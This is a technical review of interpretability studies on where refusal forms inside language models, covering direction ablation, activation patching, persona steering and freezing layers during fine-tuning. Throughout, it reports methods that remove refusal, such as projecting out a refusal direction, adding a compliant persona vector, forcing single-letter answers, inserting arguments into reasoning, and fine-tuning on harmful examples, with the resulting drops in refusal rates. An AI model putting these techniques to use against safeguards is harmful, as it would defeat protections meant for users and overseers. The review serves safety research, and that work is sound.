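Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, first confirmed the earlier result on newer models, where removing the direction at every layer cut refusals of harmful requests from 92–99% to 2–6%. They then removed it only from a chosen layer upwards. This ended refusal whichever layer they started from, even when they removed the direction at the final layer alone.

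The latest effective layer for this intervention is the top one, so refusal still depends on the component along this direction at the very end of the forward pass. The architecture does not guarantee this. Replacing the whole vector at the last position after the top layer always changes the answer, but removing one of its several thousand components need not. The lower layers might have used the direction to decide whether to refuse and then recorded the decision in some other form, in which case a late removal would have done nothing.

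Late removal can be the most thorough even when a model writes most of the direction in much lower layers, so its thoroughness doesn't mean the model decides to refuse in its top layer. In the example with contributions at layers 10, 20 and 30, a single removal at layer 15 would leave the 4 units that higher layers write, if those layers write as before. A removal at layer 25 would leave 1 unit, and a removal just after layer 30 would leave none.

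Every version of the experiment included the final layer, where removal was already enough, so the success at every starting layer is also weaker evidence than it seems.

Removing the direction only from the lower layers would be more informative. If the model still refused, either the layers above must have written the direction again or the model must have refused by another route. Lee and colleagues used ablations to estimate the last layer that writes the direction. They compared it with the depth at which copying in healthy activations restored refusal in models that fine-tuning had stopped from refusing. The estimated layer was above that depth in two models and below it in the other two. Four models are too few to rule out a relationship, but there is no sign that the two methods measure the same depth.

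Lee and colleagues removed a random direction as a control, and this changed nothing. But in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts for only about 1/64 of a typical vector's length, so the control may remove much less than ablating the refusal direction does. They also counted refusals by looking for explicit refusal phrases. In the study as a whole, about one in ten responses to harmful prompts contained no such phrase but still counted as safe according to a separate classifier, so a model that stops refusing explicitly is not necessarily complying.

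### From recognising content to wording a refusal

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, removed features from one layer at a time, which gives a more direct comparison between depths. They used sparse autoencoders at layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B-IT. At each layer, they set to zero the 250 features most associated with harmful requests as opposed to neutral questions. A language model then rated how far each response complied, from 0 to 5.

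| Layer | Relative depth | Examples of the features | Change in compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21% | Step-by-step guides, chemical reactions | +0.05 |
| 20 | 48% | Illegal drug transactions, warnings about medication | +0.85 |
| 31 | 74% | Apologies, warnings about safety | +0.75 |

The labels suggest a progression from recognising what a request is about to producing the words of a refusal. Changes in the responses support the second step. After the removal at layer 31, many responses still declined, but the wording shifted from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". Although the features came from harmful requests, removing them at layer 31 also made the model more forthcoming about its system prompt, by 0.65 points, compared with only 0.05 at layer 20. This fits the idea that the layer 31 features help produce refusal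 language in general.

The evidence for separate stages is still weak. The effects at layers 20 and 31 are statistically indistinguishable, since their 95% confidence intervals are 0.30 to 1.50 and 0.15 to 1.50, respectively. Each test used at most 20 prompts. The labels are only a rough guide, because just three of the 15 strongest features at layer 20 related directly to harm.

The near-zero effect at layer 9 is even harder to interpret. Refusal may not depend on those features, or higher layers may rebuild the missing information from what remains. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues on "hydra" features, which stay inactive unless an experimenter suppresses earlier ones. If such backups are common, removing features at one low layer will often have little effect even when the model normally uses them.

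Refusal appears to occur higher up in a larger model, though this was measured differently, by correlation. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, studied how Qwen3-Next-80B responds to politically sensitive questions, mostly about China. At each layer, they projected the last position's activation onto a refusal vector and correlated the result with a judge model's refusal score. The correlation peaked at 0.835 at layer 42. They conclude that refusal operates mainly in the upper layers, but such a correlation, like a probe, shows where refusal is easiest to read and doesn't establish where the model decides to refuse.

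García-Ferrero and colleagues also measured a different behaviour, since they counted as refusals both evasive answers and answers that repeated the government's position. Layer 42 in this model and layer 20 in Gemma therefore aren't estimates of the same depth.

### Several refusal directions

If models use several directions to refuse, refusal may not have a single depth. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of request that a model might decline, including requests that were unsafe, incomplete, beyond the model's abilities, or based on the assumption that it has a body. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, two directions were typically 53 to 66 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6), and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

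Removing the direction for one kind of request often had little effect on refusals in a common test pool. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds worked much better:

| Model | Refusals ended by a single-category direction | Refusals ended by the mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 0%–14% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14%–39% | 70% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 1%–74% | 87% |

Joad and colleagues infer that the different kinds of refusal share a common core. A shared core could produce such a gap. Suppose every direction consists of one shared part and one part specific to its category, and the specific parts are all perpendicular to one another. If any two directions have a cosine of 0.5, each has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared part, so projecting out one direction leaves 71% of a signal along the shared part. Averaging all 11 directions largely cancels the specific parts.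 The average therefore has a cosine of 0.96 with the shared part, and projecting it out leaves only 29% of the signal.

However, the low figures for single categories need replication. Elsewhere in the paper, Joad and colleagues report that removing the direction for unsafe requests nearly eliminated refusals of unsafe requests and left refusal rates of about 30% to 50% for several other kinds. It is hard to see how removing that direction could also have ended only 2% to 14% of refusals on the same prompts. The low figures are also hard to reconcile with the large effects of a single direction that Arditi et al. and Lee et al. found.

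The directions had more similar effects when they were added. In Gemma, each of the 11 raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on both harmless and harmful requests, though in Qwen the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect. Joad and colleagues describe the shared effect as a single control knob. But any effective directions will look similar at strengths that make a model refuse almost everything, so this is weak evidence that they act through the same mechanism.

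The directions did produce different kinds of refusal. Some made the model stress that it is not human, while others made it express confusion or warn about harm. Khindkar and Povarova tested this by adding a direction for harmful content while Gemma answered questions about its system prompt. Gemma still declined in most cases, but words associated with harm and formulaic refusals rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave rates of 1.1 to 2.2. A direction can therefore change how a model refuses without stopping it from refusing.

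García-Ferrero and colleagues offer a weaker argument against a single direction. They found that the ten largest entries of their refusal vector made up only 1.9% of its total magnitude, and took this to mean that refusal is not concentrated in one direction. But a single direction can be spread over any number of entries. For example, the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is one direction with four equal entries.

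A model with several refusal directions could still commit to refusing at a single depth, if the component those directions share becomes decisive there. But a direction taken from one category mixes the shared component with others that may matter at different layers. Token position also matters, because models encode harmfulness mainly at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the tokens after it, according to Khindkar and Povarova's summary of a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues. An experiment that examines only the later tokens could find where a model commits to refusing but miss where it encodes harmfulness.

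### A direction written by the model's own answer

In a different setting, Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured both whether removing a direction matters and the depths at which the model uses it. The study concerns commitment across tokens: how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to the next. Armstrong asked 22 open models, with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters, pairs of yes-or-no questions such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measured the effect on the second:

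coupling = log-odds of "yes" after a first answer of "Yes" − log-odds of "yes" after a first answer of "No"

The two conversations differ in only one token, so the whole effect must start there. Subtracting one conversation's activations at that token from the other's gives a direction for each question, and averaging these directions over questions gives a shared direction for each model.

To find the depth at which later tokens pick up this information, Armstrong patched the difference into the answer token, one layer at a time. At the bottom of any transformer, the patch reproduces the whole effect, just as swapping the word "Italy" for "France" would. In the Qwen models, the patch kept nearly its full effect until 35% to 65% of the way through the layers, then lost it quickly. In the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, the effect declined gradually, starting 15% to 30% of the way through.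 In Llama-3.1-70B, about 18% of the effect still came from the answer token in the final layers.

Armstrong then removed the shared direction at every position in all the layers where the patch lost its effect. This left at most 15% of the coupling in each of the 19 instruction-tuned models, while removing a random direction left 75% or more. Removing the shared direction at only the answer token in one layer left between 16% and 88%, because later tokens already carried part of the information. Unlike removing the refusal direction up to the final layer, this test is sensitive to depth.

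The components that use the direction varied more across models than the direction's importance did. Patching ten attention heads reproduced the whole effect in the three smallest instruction-tuned models, but only 28% to 40% of it in the models with 70 to 73 billion parameters. Armstrong concludes that more heads, across more layers, read the direction as models grow. If refusal worked the same way, one direction could remain decisive in a large model even though no single layer was, but none of the refusal experiments tests this directly.

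Armstrong's results show that removing a direction everywhere can have unrelated effects. Arditi and colleagues set the component to zero, which may be an unusual value if even harmless prompts have a large component along the direction. Armstrong instead set it to its average on ordinary text. Even so, doing this at every position made Gemma-2-27B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, 15 times as high. Leaving the first token unchanged reduced the increase to 10%. In two small Qwen3 models, the removal also changed many answers to questions asked on their own. The direction therefore carries part of a general tendency to say yes or no, as well as the memory of an earlier answer.

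The way a model uses the direction can reverse when the system prompt changes. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a first "Yes" made a second "yes" more likely for 81% of question pairs when the system prompt described a helpful assistant, but for only 12% when it asked the model to answer as a survey respondent. The direction still predicted how strongly pairs of questions were linked, but reading it without knowing the system prompt would not show whether a first "Yes" raised or lowered the chance of a second.

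## Patching refusal: the depth at which a refusal becomes fixed

Activation patching can find the layer from which a change to the request no longer changes the refusal, which removing the refusal direction at every layer cannot do. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the harm from a request still weakens the model's internal refusal signal at layer 14 of 32, but not at layer 16. That limit applies only to this kind of change and this kind of score, since other interventions still change Llama's refusals at layer 20 and above. A patch that changes the first token of a reply also may not change the rest.

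### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the residual stream at the last token of the instruction with the stream at the last token of the whole prompt, which is a control token added by the chat format. They looked at requests where harmfulness and refusal did not match, such as harmful requests that the model answered. The activations for these harmful requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests at the last instruction token, but closer to those for answered harmless requests at the last prompt token. Harmfulness can therefore be read at the end of the instruction, while the control tokens reflect whether the model is about to refuse or answer.

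The control tokens probably also help form the refusal. When Zhao and colleagues left them out of the prompt, models refused harmful requests much less often.

One position gives a direction for harmfulness and the other gives a direction for refusal. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B they are most similar around layer 12 and separate in layers 20 to 28. An intervention in the middle layers may therefore affect both.

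Both the refusal direction and the harmfulness direction can make a model refuse a harmless request. To tell the two apart, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No". The test has a possible confound, because "No" is also a word of refusal, which the refusal direction might favour whatever the question.

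*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, September 2026), the study that gives the layer limits for Llama, repeated this test. The harmfulness direction flipped 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B, but none in Llama-3.1-8B once the experiment included a random vector of the same length for comparison.

The same study measured how much varies at the control token just before the reply, using the participation ratio:

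participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the activations along one principal component. If ten directions had equal variance and all the others had none, the ratio would be 10. At the control token, it was 14.7 in OLMo-3-7B, 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B. At the last token of the content, the first three models had ratios of 63, 42 and 97. Reblitz-Richardson calls the control token a bottleneck. Some narrowing is expected because this token is the same in every prompt, so all the variation in its activations has to come through attention.

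Many attention heads contribute to refusal. In OLMo, the strongest head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' measured contribution, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that patching any single head at the final position reversed at most 3 of 49 unnecessary refusals and none of 10 refusals of harmful requests. If dozens of heads in several layers contribute, a refusal may become fixed gradually.

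### Taking the harm out of a request

Reblitz-Richardson wrote pairs of requests with nearly the same wording, one with a harmful aim and one without. The study copies activations from the harmful request into the run on the harmless one to add harm, and the other way to remove it. It then measures the change in the refusal signal, which is the projection onto the refusal direction at the control token. That direction is defined at each model's middle layer, called the read layer.

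For Llama, Reblitz-Richardson used 36 pairs at a level of severity where the model refuses 40% to 70% of the time. Removing harm at layers 8, 12 and 14 lowered the refusal signal by 0.12, 0.11 and 0.20, with confidence intervals that all exclude zero. Removing it at layer 16 changed the signal by only −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.084 to +0.052), and only 51% of pairs moved in the expected direction. Adding harm at layer 16 still raised the signal by 0.142 (0.086 to 0.212), with 81% of pairs moving as expected. Llama's refusal therefore seems fixed in only one direction by layer 16, since removing harm no longer weakens it but adding harm still strengthens it.

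The latest effective layer for removing harm is therefore 14 or 15, since Reblitz-Richardson did not test layer 15. Even this estimate is uncertain. The interval at layer 16 extends almost as far as the effects at layers 8 and 12. A fuller set of tests at layer 12 gave a fall of 0.57, five times as large, so the size of the effect differs greatly between versions of the experiment. The experiment also measured an internal signal rather than counting refusals.

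OLMo still responded at its read layer, 16 of 32, where removing harm lowered the signal by 0.62. Qwen2.5-7B responded in both directions at its read layer, 14 of 28, where removing harm changed the signal by −2.70 and adding it by +0.68. The signal's scale differs between models, so the sizes of these changes are not comparable with Llama's. The results give only a lower limit on the layer at which refusal becomes fixed in OLMo and Qwen. The evidence is compatible with a difference of only one or two layers between Llama and OLMo, although Reblitz-Richardson describes Llama as committing "early".

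OLMo refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in the graded set, so its result also rests on the internal signal. Behavioural evidence comes from a different experiment, in which Reblitz-Richardson edited the weights of layer 19, at 59% of OLMo's depth, so that they no longer wrote the refusal direction. Refusals on another set of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero, so a change at that depth could still prevent a refusal.

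Comparing models at one fixed layer can create a difference that is really about timing. Reblitz-Richardson summarises the balance between adding and removing harm as:

asymmetry = (|effect of adding| − |effect of removing|) / (|effect of adding| + |effect of removing|)

Llama and OLMo may respond in much the same way before Llama's refusal becomes fixed. At layer 12, Llama scores −0.28 (−0.47 to +0.03) and OLMo scores −0.54 (−0.81 to −0.32), so the intervals overlap. Llama's refusals look exceptionally hard to undo at layer 16, where it scores +0.82.

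### A decision that reasoning can reverse

GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it replies, and Reblitz-Richardson could reverse its decision to refuse or comply by inserting an argument into that reasoning. The model then refused all 7 harmless requests in the test (95% interval 65% to 100%). It also stopped refusing 6 of 10 harmful requests that it otherwise always refused (95% interval about 31% to 83%), and 5 of the same 10 in a repeat.

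The reversal happens across tokens, so it is not evidence that refusal becomes fixed at a late layer. It also does not show how often the model would reverse a decision through reasoning it wrote itself.

The refusal signal changed along with the behaviour, but about one in five random directions changed just as much. Reblitz-Richardson therefore counts only the change in behaviour as evidence. Llama's layer limit is based on a similar signal and would be more convincing if that signal were also compared with random directions.

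To explain why the models differ, Reblitz-Richardson suggests that refusal becomes fixed earlier when it depends on a wider range of moral information. The test confines a patch to the k leading directions of moral content:

transfer = effect of the confined patch / effect of the full patch

In OLMo, with 42 pairs and 16 directions, the transfer was 0.66 for moral judgments but 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) for refusals. A single harm direction gave about the same transfer, 0.33. In Llama, the transfer for refusals was 0.85 at layer 12, about the same as the 0.79 for judgments. Qwen's 0.54 (0.42 to 0.69), from 19 pairs, was too imprecise to classify. For GPT-OSS, there are only correlations.

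That leaves three usable cases, from models that differ in developer, size, tokenizer and reasoning training. Any of these differences could explain the pattern, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. The gap also depends on the layer measured. OLMo's transfers at layer 12 were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, a much smaller gap than at layer 16. A fairer test would vary one factor at a time, for example by giving reasoning training to only one of two copies of the same model.

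### A sweep through 64 layers

Xu, Wang and Zhu (November 2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, patched every layer of a larger model, Qwen3.5-VL-27B. According to the paper's full title, restoring commitment does not restore refusal. "Commitment" there means a speaker's endorsement of a claim, not a model's settling on an answer. Xu and colleagues compared three forms of the same harmful message: a direct statement, a question, and a question followed by a separate affirmation. Across 108 matched sets, the model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the affirmed questions. In 13 sets it refused only the statement, although its replies to the affirmed questions endorsed the same claim.

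For these 13 sets, Xu and colleagues copied the vectors at the last two prompt tokens from the run on the statement into the run on the affirmed question. They measured how much of the difference in first-token logits the patch closed, and repeated this on 14 more cases.

| Layer | Relative depth | Median gap closed, 13 sets | First token switched | Median gap closed, 14 further cases | First token switched |
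|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | Up to 38% | At most 3% | 0 | At most 1% | 0 |
| 33 | 52% | 13% | 0 | 9% | 4 |
| 37 | 58% | 40% | 4 | 32% | 5 |
| 45 | 70% | 47% | 6 | 43% | 6 |
| 48 | 75% | 60% | 8 | 61% | 9 |
| 50 | 78% | 80% | 9 | 76% | 13 |
| 51 | 80% | 87% | 12 | 81% | 13 |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 13 | 100% | 14 |

The effect stays between 81% and 89% from layer 51 to layer 60. Xu and colleagues point out that the perfect score at layer 64 follows from the architecture. Because the effect climbs slowly before layer 51, the commitment depth depends on the threshold. Among the layers in the table, layer 48 is the first to close half the gap and layer 51 is the first to close 85% of it in the original 13 sets.

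Refusal was readable much earlier. By layer 31, a difference-of-means direction separated the prompts the model refused from those it answered with an AUC above 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen refused prompt had a more than 95% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen answered one. Yet patching at layer 33 closed only 13% of the gap.

These depths, 75% to 80% of the way through the model, are much later than the 44% to 50% where removing harm stopped working in Llama. The two studies used different models, and they also measured different things. Reblitz-Richardson changed the content of the request and looked for where that content stopped influencing a signal at the middle layer. Xu and colleagues changed the end of the prompt and looked for where it nearly determined the first token. Until about layer 50, the last two positions apparently still take in information from earlier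 tokens that can undo part of the patch.

### Why the last position is not enough

The full sweep measured first tokens, so it cannot show whether restoring the first-token preference also restores refusal. Xu and colleagues came closer to answering this in smaller experiments that scored whole replies. In seven cases, the model refused a statement but not the matching question. Copying the last position from the question into the statement ended the refusal in four cases at layers 51 to 54 and in five at layer 55. Copying all 22 positions from the punctuation mark to the end of the prompt ended it in all seven cases at each of these layers. In the opposite direction, copying 21 positions from the statement into the affirmed question at layer 52 restored refusal in 12 of 13 sets.

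This is probably because a refusal takes many tokens. When the model produces the second token, its attention can again draw on every position of the prompt. If the experimenter changed only the last position, the others still carry the original message. This problem doesn't arise when the answer is a one-token sum, so a patch that is enough for Yan's additions may not be enough for a refusal at the same depth.

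The affirmation itself fell short for another reason, which was that it only partly restored the refusal signal. Xu and colleagues measured this signal at layer 52 in 105 further samples. Turning a statement into a question lowered it in 99 of them, and the affirmation recovered only 63% of the drop. The model could represent the claim as endorsed while its refusal signal stayed weaker than for the direct statement. In the 13 sets, Xu and colleagues also added back the part of the lost difference that lay along the shift from statement to question. This restored refusal in 11 sets, but in only one when they first removed the refusal direction from that part.

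### A letter in place of a refusal

The answer format a prompt asks for can prevent a refusal from forming. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked the same questions with and without the answer options. Llama almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions it usually refused in open form.

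With the tuned lens, the correct letter became likely at layers 15 to 18 of Llama and layers 22 to 25 of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. This fits the jump at layer 18 that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found for Llama on most of their datasets. In the open-ended version, the first token of a refusal became likely more gradually, over layers 11 to 25 in Llama and 16 to 35 in Qwen. These lens readings don't establish where either model commits to an answer, but they suggest that a depth measured on answer letters is a poor guide to the depth of a refusal in the same model.

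Epifantsev and colleagues propose that the quick choice of a letter suppresses the slower refusal. To test this, they disabled the ten heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters. The correct letter's probability fell from 77% to about 65%, and the probability of opening with a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. In Qwen, refusal did not return.

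However, the choice of a letter can't be the whole explanation. For open-ended questions that Llama usually refused, the activations at layer 11 had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction, compared with about 0.035 for the same questions in multiple-choice form. The letter emerges at layers 15 to 18, which can't affect layer 11 in the same forward pass, so something in the prompt must weaken the refusal signal earlier. The most likely cause is the instruction to reply with only a letter. Adding this instruction cut the probability of a refusal opening from about 50% to 5%, whereas adding the options without it left that probability largely unchanged.

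### Refusal and persona

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) changed refusals well above the layer where Reblitz-Richardson could no longer weaken Llama's refusal signal. They built a direction for a compliant persona from contrasting system prompts and added it at layer 20. They then removed the component along that direction at one of four layers and counted how many of 313 harmful requests the model refused.

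| Intervention | Refusals, Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Same, with persona removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Same, with persona removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Same, with persona removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Same, with persona removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the model computes refusal in lower layers and that, in a late band around layers 20 to 22, the persona controls whether the model expresses it. But the experiment's design largely determines where that band starts. A removal at layer 18 comes before the vector is added, so it cannot undo the addition, while a removal at layer 20 deletes the added vector immediately.

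In Llama, removal at layer 22, two layers after the addition, restores most refusals, but removal at layer 24 restores only about half. The layers between the addition and the removal apparently turn some of the persona's influence into a form that the removal misses.

Adding the refusal direction gave a similar pattern. With the persona still in place in Llama, Zhong and Li got 2.6% refusals when they added the direction at layer 14 and 42.8% when they added it at layer 22. Layer 14 again comes before the persona, so the persona may have overridden the addition. The persona vector also points partly against the refusal direction (cosine −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen), so pushing strongly along it directly suppresses refusal to some extent.

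The study does show that Llama's refusals can still be reversed at layer 20, 63% of the way through the model. This is compatible with the earlier limit for removing harm, because the interventions differ. By layer 16, the refusal signal may no longer depend on the request's harmful content, but later layers can still act on that signal or override it.

### The first token as a stand-in

Many refusal experiments score only how the reply begins. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), for example, patches whole layers and compares the logits of the most likely refusal token and the most likely compliance token. This takes little compute and gives a continuous measure that can reveal small effects.

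The opening word is often a good indicator of refusal on ordinary prompts. Epifantsev and colleagues found that 99.5% of Llama's refusals on the open-ended questions began with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other replies. For Qwen3-8B, 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other replies began with "I" or "As". Because Qwen rarely refused, however, only about 60% of its roughly 590 replies with these openings were refusals. Epifantsev and colleagues also identified refusals by phrases such as "I cannot", which partly guarantees the agreement. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) instead used labels from a language model and human reviewers. In that study, Llama-3.2-3B's probability of opening with "I can't" separated refusals from other replies with an AUC of only 0.764.

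Interventions can change a reply's opening without changing what follows, which makes the opening a less reliable sign of refusal. When Khindkar and Povarova removed harm-related features at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, formal refusals fell from 100% to 75%, but 15% of replies deflected the request in other words. *Centered Ablation* (2026) also reports replies from this model that lose the refusal opening and still deflect. Reblitz-Richardson projected out the refusal direction at layer 16 of OLMo and turned 17 of 100 replies from refusals into apparent compliance. All 17 agreed at first and then redirected the user.

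A first-token test can also miss a real effect. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a multilingual model in which adding a harmfulness direction at layer 10 made a refusal token more likely at that layer, but the gain disappeared within about two layers, so the test would find no effect. Adding the same direction again at every generated token recovered about 65% of refusals (50% to 78%).

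The first token may not show a decision to decline. In an online discussion of their results, Zhao and colleagues accepted that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting words that express refusal. If so, a patch at layer 51 that restores "I" as the most likely first token locates only the choice of a word. For reasoning models, the first generated token is usually part of the reasoning, not the reply. Even phrase matching over a longer text was less reliable for the reasoning model in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026).

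Scoring whole replies does not solve the problem if the score is crude. In Zhong and Li's experiment, 56% of Llama's replies under the compliant persona were neither refusals nor harmful, and were typically incoherent or off topic. When they also added the refusal direction at layer 14, one safety classifier marked 98% of the replies as unsafe, but a judge that scored usable harmful information gave them an average of 0.01 out of 3. A layer sweep could therefore show refusal stopping at one depth and harmful help starting at another, or never starting.

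## Safeguards placed by depth: frozen layers and monitors

Freezing the layers that seem responsible for refusal can help preserve it when a model trains on only a few harmful examples, but fails when there are a hundred. Monitoring looks more promising because harmful requests remain recognisable at many layers even after a model has stopped refusing them, though the monitor's alarm threshold can fail without warning.

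### Freezing the "safety layers"

Developers often fine-tune a chat model by training it further on their own examples. According to *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), this can weaken refusals even when the examples look harmless. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) proposed freezing certain layers during fine-tuning so that their weights cannot change. They chose layers that seemed to distinguish malicious requests from ordinary ones, and found a continuous block of them in each of four models.

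Seminar slides by Baek describe how Li and colleagues found the blocks. The team first compared the vectors at the last position for pairs of prompts. Some pairs had two ordinary prompts, and others had one ordinary prompt and one malicious prompt. In the middle layers, the vectors in the mixed pairs became clearly less similar than those in the ordinary pairs. The team also examined three of the models before safety training and concluded that the training causes this gap.

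To find the edges of each block, they multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a constant and counted how often the model refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill the process?" They then extended the range one layer at a time. They took an added layer to be part of the block if strengthening it led to more of these mistaken refusals, and to be diluting the effect if it led to fewer.

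The frozen blocks were layers 6 to 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, 6 to 14 of 32 in Llama-2-7B, 6 to 11 of 18 in Gemma-2B and 11 to 15 of 32 in Phi-3-mini. Models fine-tuned with these layers frozen gave far fewer harmful replies than models fine-tuned with all layers trained, and did about as well on the new task. Lee and colleagues say the tests used ordinary instructions and backdoor data, which trains a model to misbehave when a trigger appears. Baek's slides also list a test with harmful data.

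Neither step of the search shows that fine-tuning can end refusal only by changing these layers. The first step finds where two kinds of prompt look different, and the second finds weights that can increase refusals.

### Copying healthy states into a damaged model

Lee and colleagues tested this possibility on six chat models from four families. They fine-tuned each model on 5 to 100 harmful examples. After 100 examples, the models refused at most 6% of harmful requests, down from 91–100%.

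They then ran the healthy and damaged versions of a model on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's vectors with the healthy model's at every token position, repeating this for every token of the reply. This prevented later tokens from drawing on unpatched positions, a problem that had limited some of Xu and colleagues' patches.

The patched model behaves like a hybrid, with healthy layers up to the patch and damaged layers above it. Patching after the top layer is bound to restore refusal, so the informative finding is the smallest number of healthy layers that restores it.

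Refusal returned abruptly in three runs on Llama-3.1-8B. Patching at layer 12 produced refusals for at most 5% of harmful requests, while patching at layer 15 produced them for 77% to 91%. Lee and colleagues define the recovery depth as the shallowest tested layer that restores at least half as many refusals as patching the top layer. Thresholds of a quarter and three quarters also gave layer 15 in these runs. But they tested only every third layer, so the change could have come at layer 13 or 14. Across the six models, the average recovery depth after 100 examples ranged from 47% to 81% of the way up.

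The recovery depth is an earliest sufficient layer, but it does not show where a healthy model commits to refusing. In Llama, it averaged 38% of the model's depth after 5 harmful examples and 53% after 100. The healthy model was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the damage.

States copied from a harmless prompt restored refusal in at most 10% of cases at any layer. States copied from a different harmful prompt restored it in about half of cases at layers 18 and 23, and in 90% to 95% at layer 27. By layer 27, the state seems to carry a refusal that fits many harmful requests, while in the middle layers it still depends partly on the particular request.

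### Freezing up to the recovery layer

Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to approximately the recovery depth and fine-tuned the models again on 100 harmful examples. Refusal still almost disappeared in all six models, so keeping the lower layers clean did not preserve it, even if clean lower layers are enough to restore it.

The table gives ranges over three runs, with layers numbered from zero. A separate safety classifier, Llama Guard, rated whether replies were unsafe.

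| Model | Layers | Average recovery depth, no freezing | Frozen layers | Refusals with freezing | Unsafe replies, no freezing | Unsafe replies with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 53% | 0–17 | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 32 | 47% | 0–15 | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 50% | 0–16 | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 53% | 0–20 | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
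| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 65% | 0–31 | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 81% | 0–39 | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

Freezing made the replies less harmful, especially in OLMo-2-13B. Replies that contained no standard refusal phrase but counted as safe rose from 7% to 30%. Many of them repeated the request and remarked that it was illegal or unethical. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the model produced almost no improvement, so the position of the frozen layers made some difference.

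Lee and colleagues also froze the blocks that Li and colleagues had identified, in the same four models. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, refusal rates fell from more than 92% to between 0% and 19%. In each model, freezing the published block was not clearly better than freezing an equally large block elsewhere.

Lee and colleagues repeated the patching on the models with frozen layers. In Llama, the recovery layer moved from 15 to 27 or 28. Some upward movement was inevitable, because layers 0 to 17 were identical in the healthy and damaged models, so patching there could change nothing. But recovery could have come as early as layer 18, and patching restored little or no refusal at layers 18, 21 and 24.

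The recovery layer in Llama did not simply follow the edge of the frozen region. It stayed at layer 15 with only layers 0 to 5 frozen, and moved to about layer 29 or 30 with layers 0 to 23 frozen. In the other five models, Lee and colleagues tested one boundary each, and recovery came only two to nine layers above it, so the ten-layer jump may be peculiar to Llama.

Patching in the opposite direction supports the result. Copying layer 28 states from the damaged Llama with frozen lower layers into the healthy Llama cut refusals from 93–95% to zero. Copying them from a Llama fine-tuned on harmless data left refusals at 78–85%.

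The original recovery layer therefore reflects how one round of training ended refusal. Unrestricted training had also changed Llama's upper layers, but they still produced refusals when given a healthy state from layer 15. When training could change only the upper layers, it changed their weights more and still ended refusal. As Hase and colleagues found with facts, locating where a state matters did not show where changing the weights would work.

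Leaving even a single layer trainable was often enough to remove most refusals. With only the top layer unfrozen, refusals fell to 11% or less in four models but stayed at 66% to 73% in OLMo-2-7B and 90% to 96% in OLMo-2-13B. Explicit refusals nearly vanished in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 0% to 3% of its replies counted as unsafe.

### When a few harmful examples slip in

Freezing worked much better with small amounts of harmful data. After training on five harmful examples, Llama refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests if layers 0 to 17 were frozen, and at most 5% if none were. When the same number of layers was frozen at the top instead, it refused only 16% to 24%. The protection held at 10 examples but had collapsed by 25.

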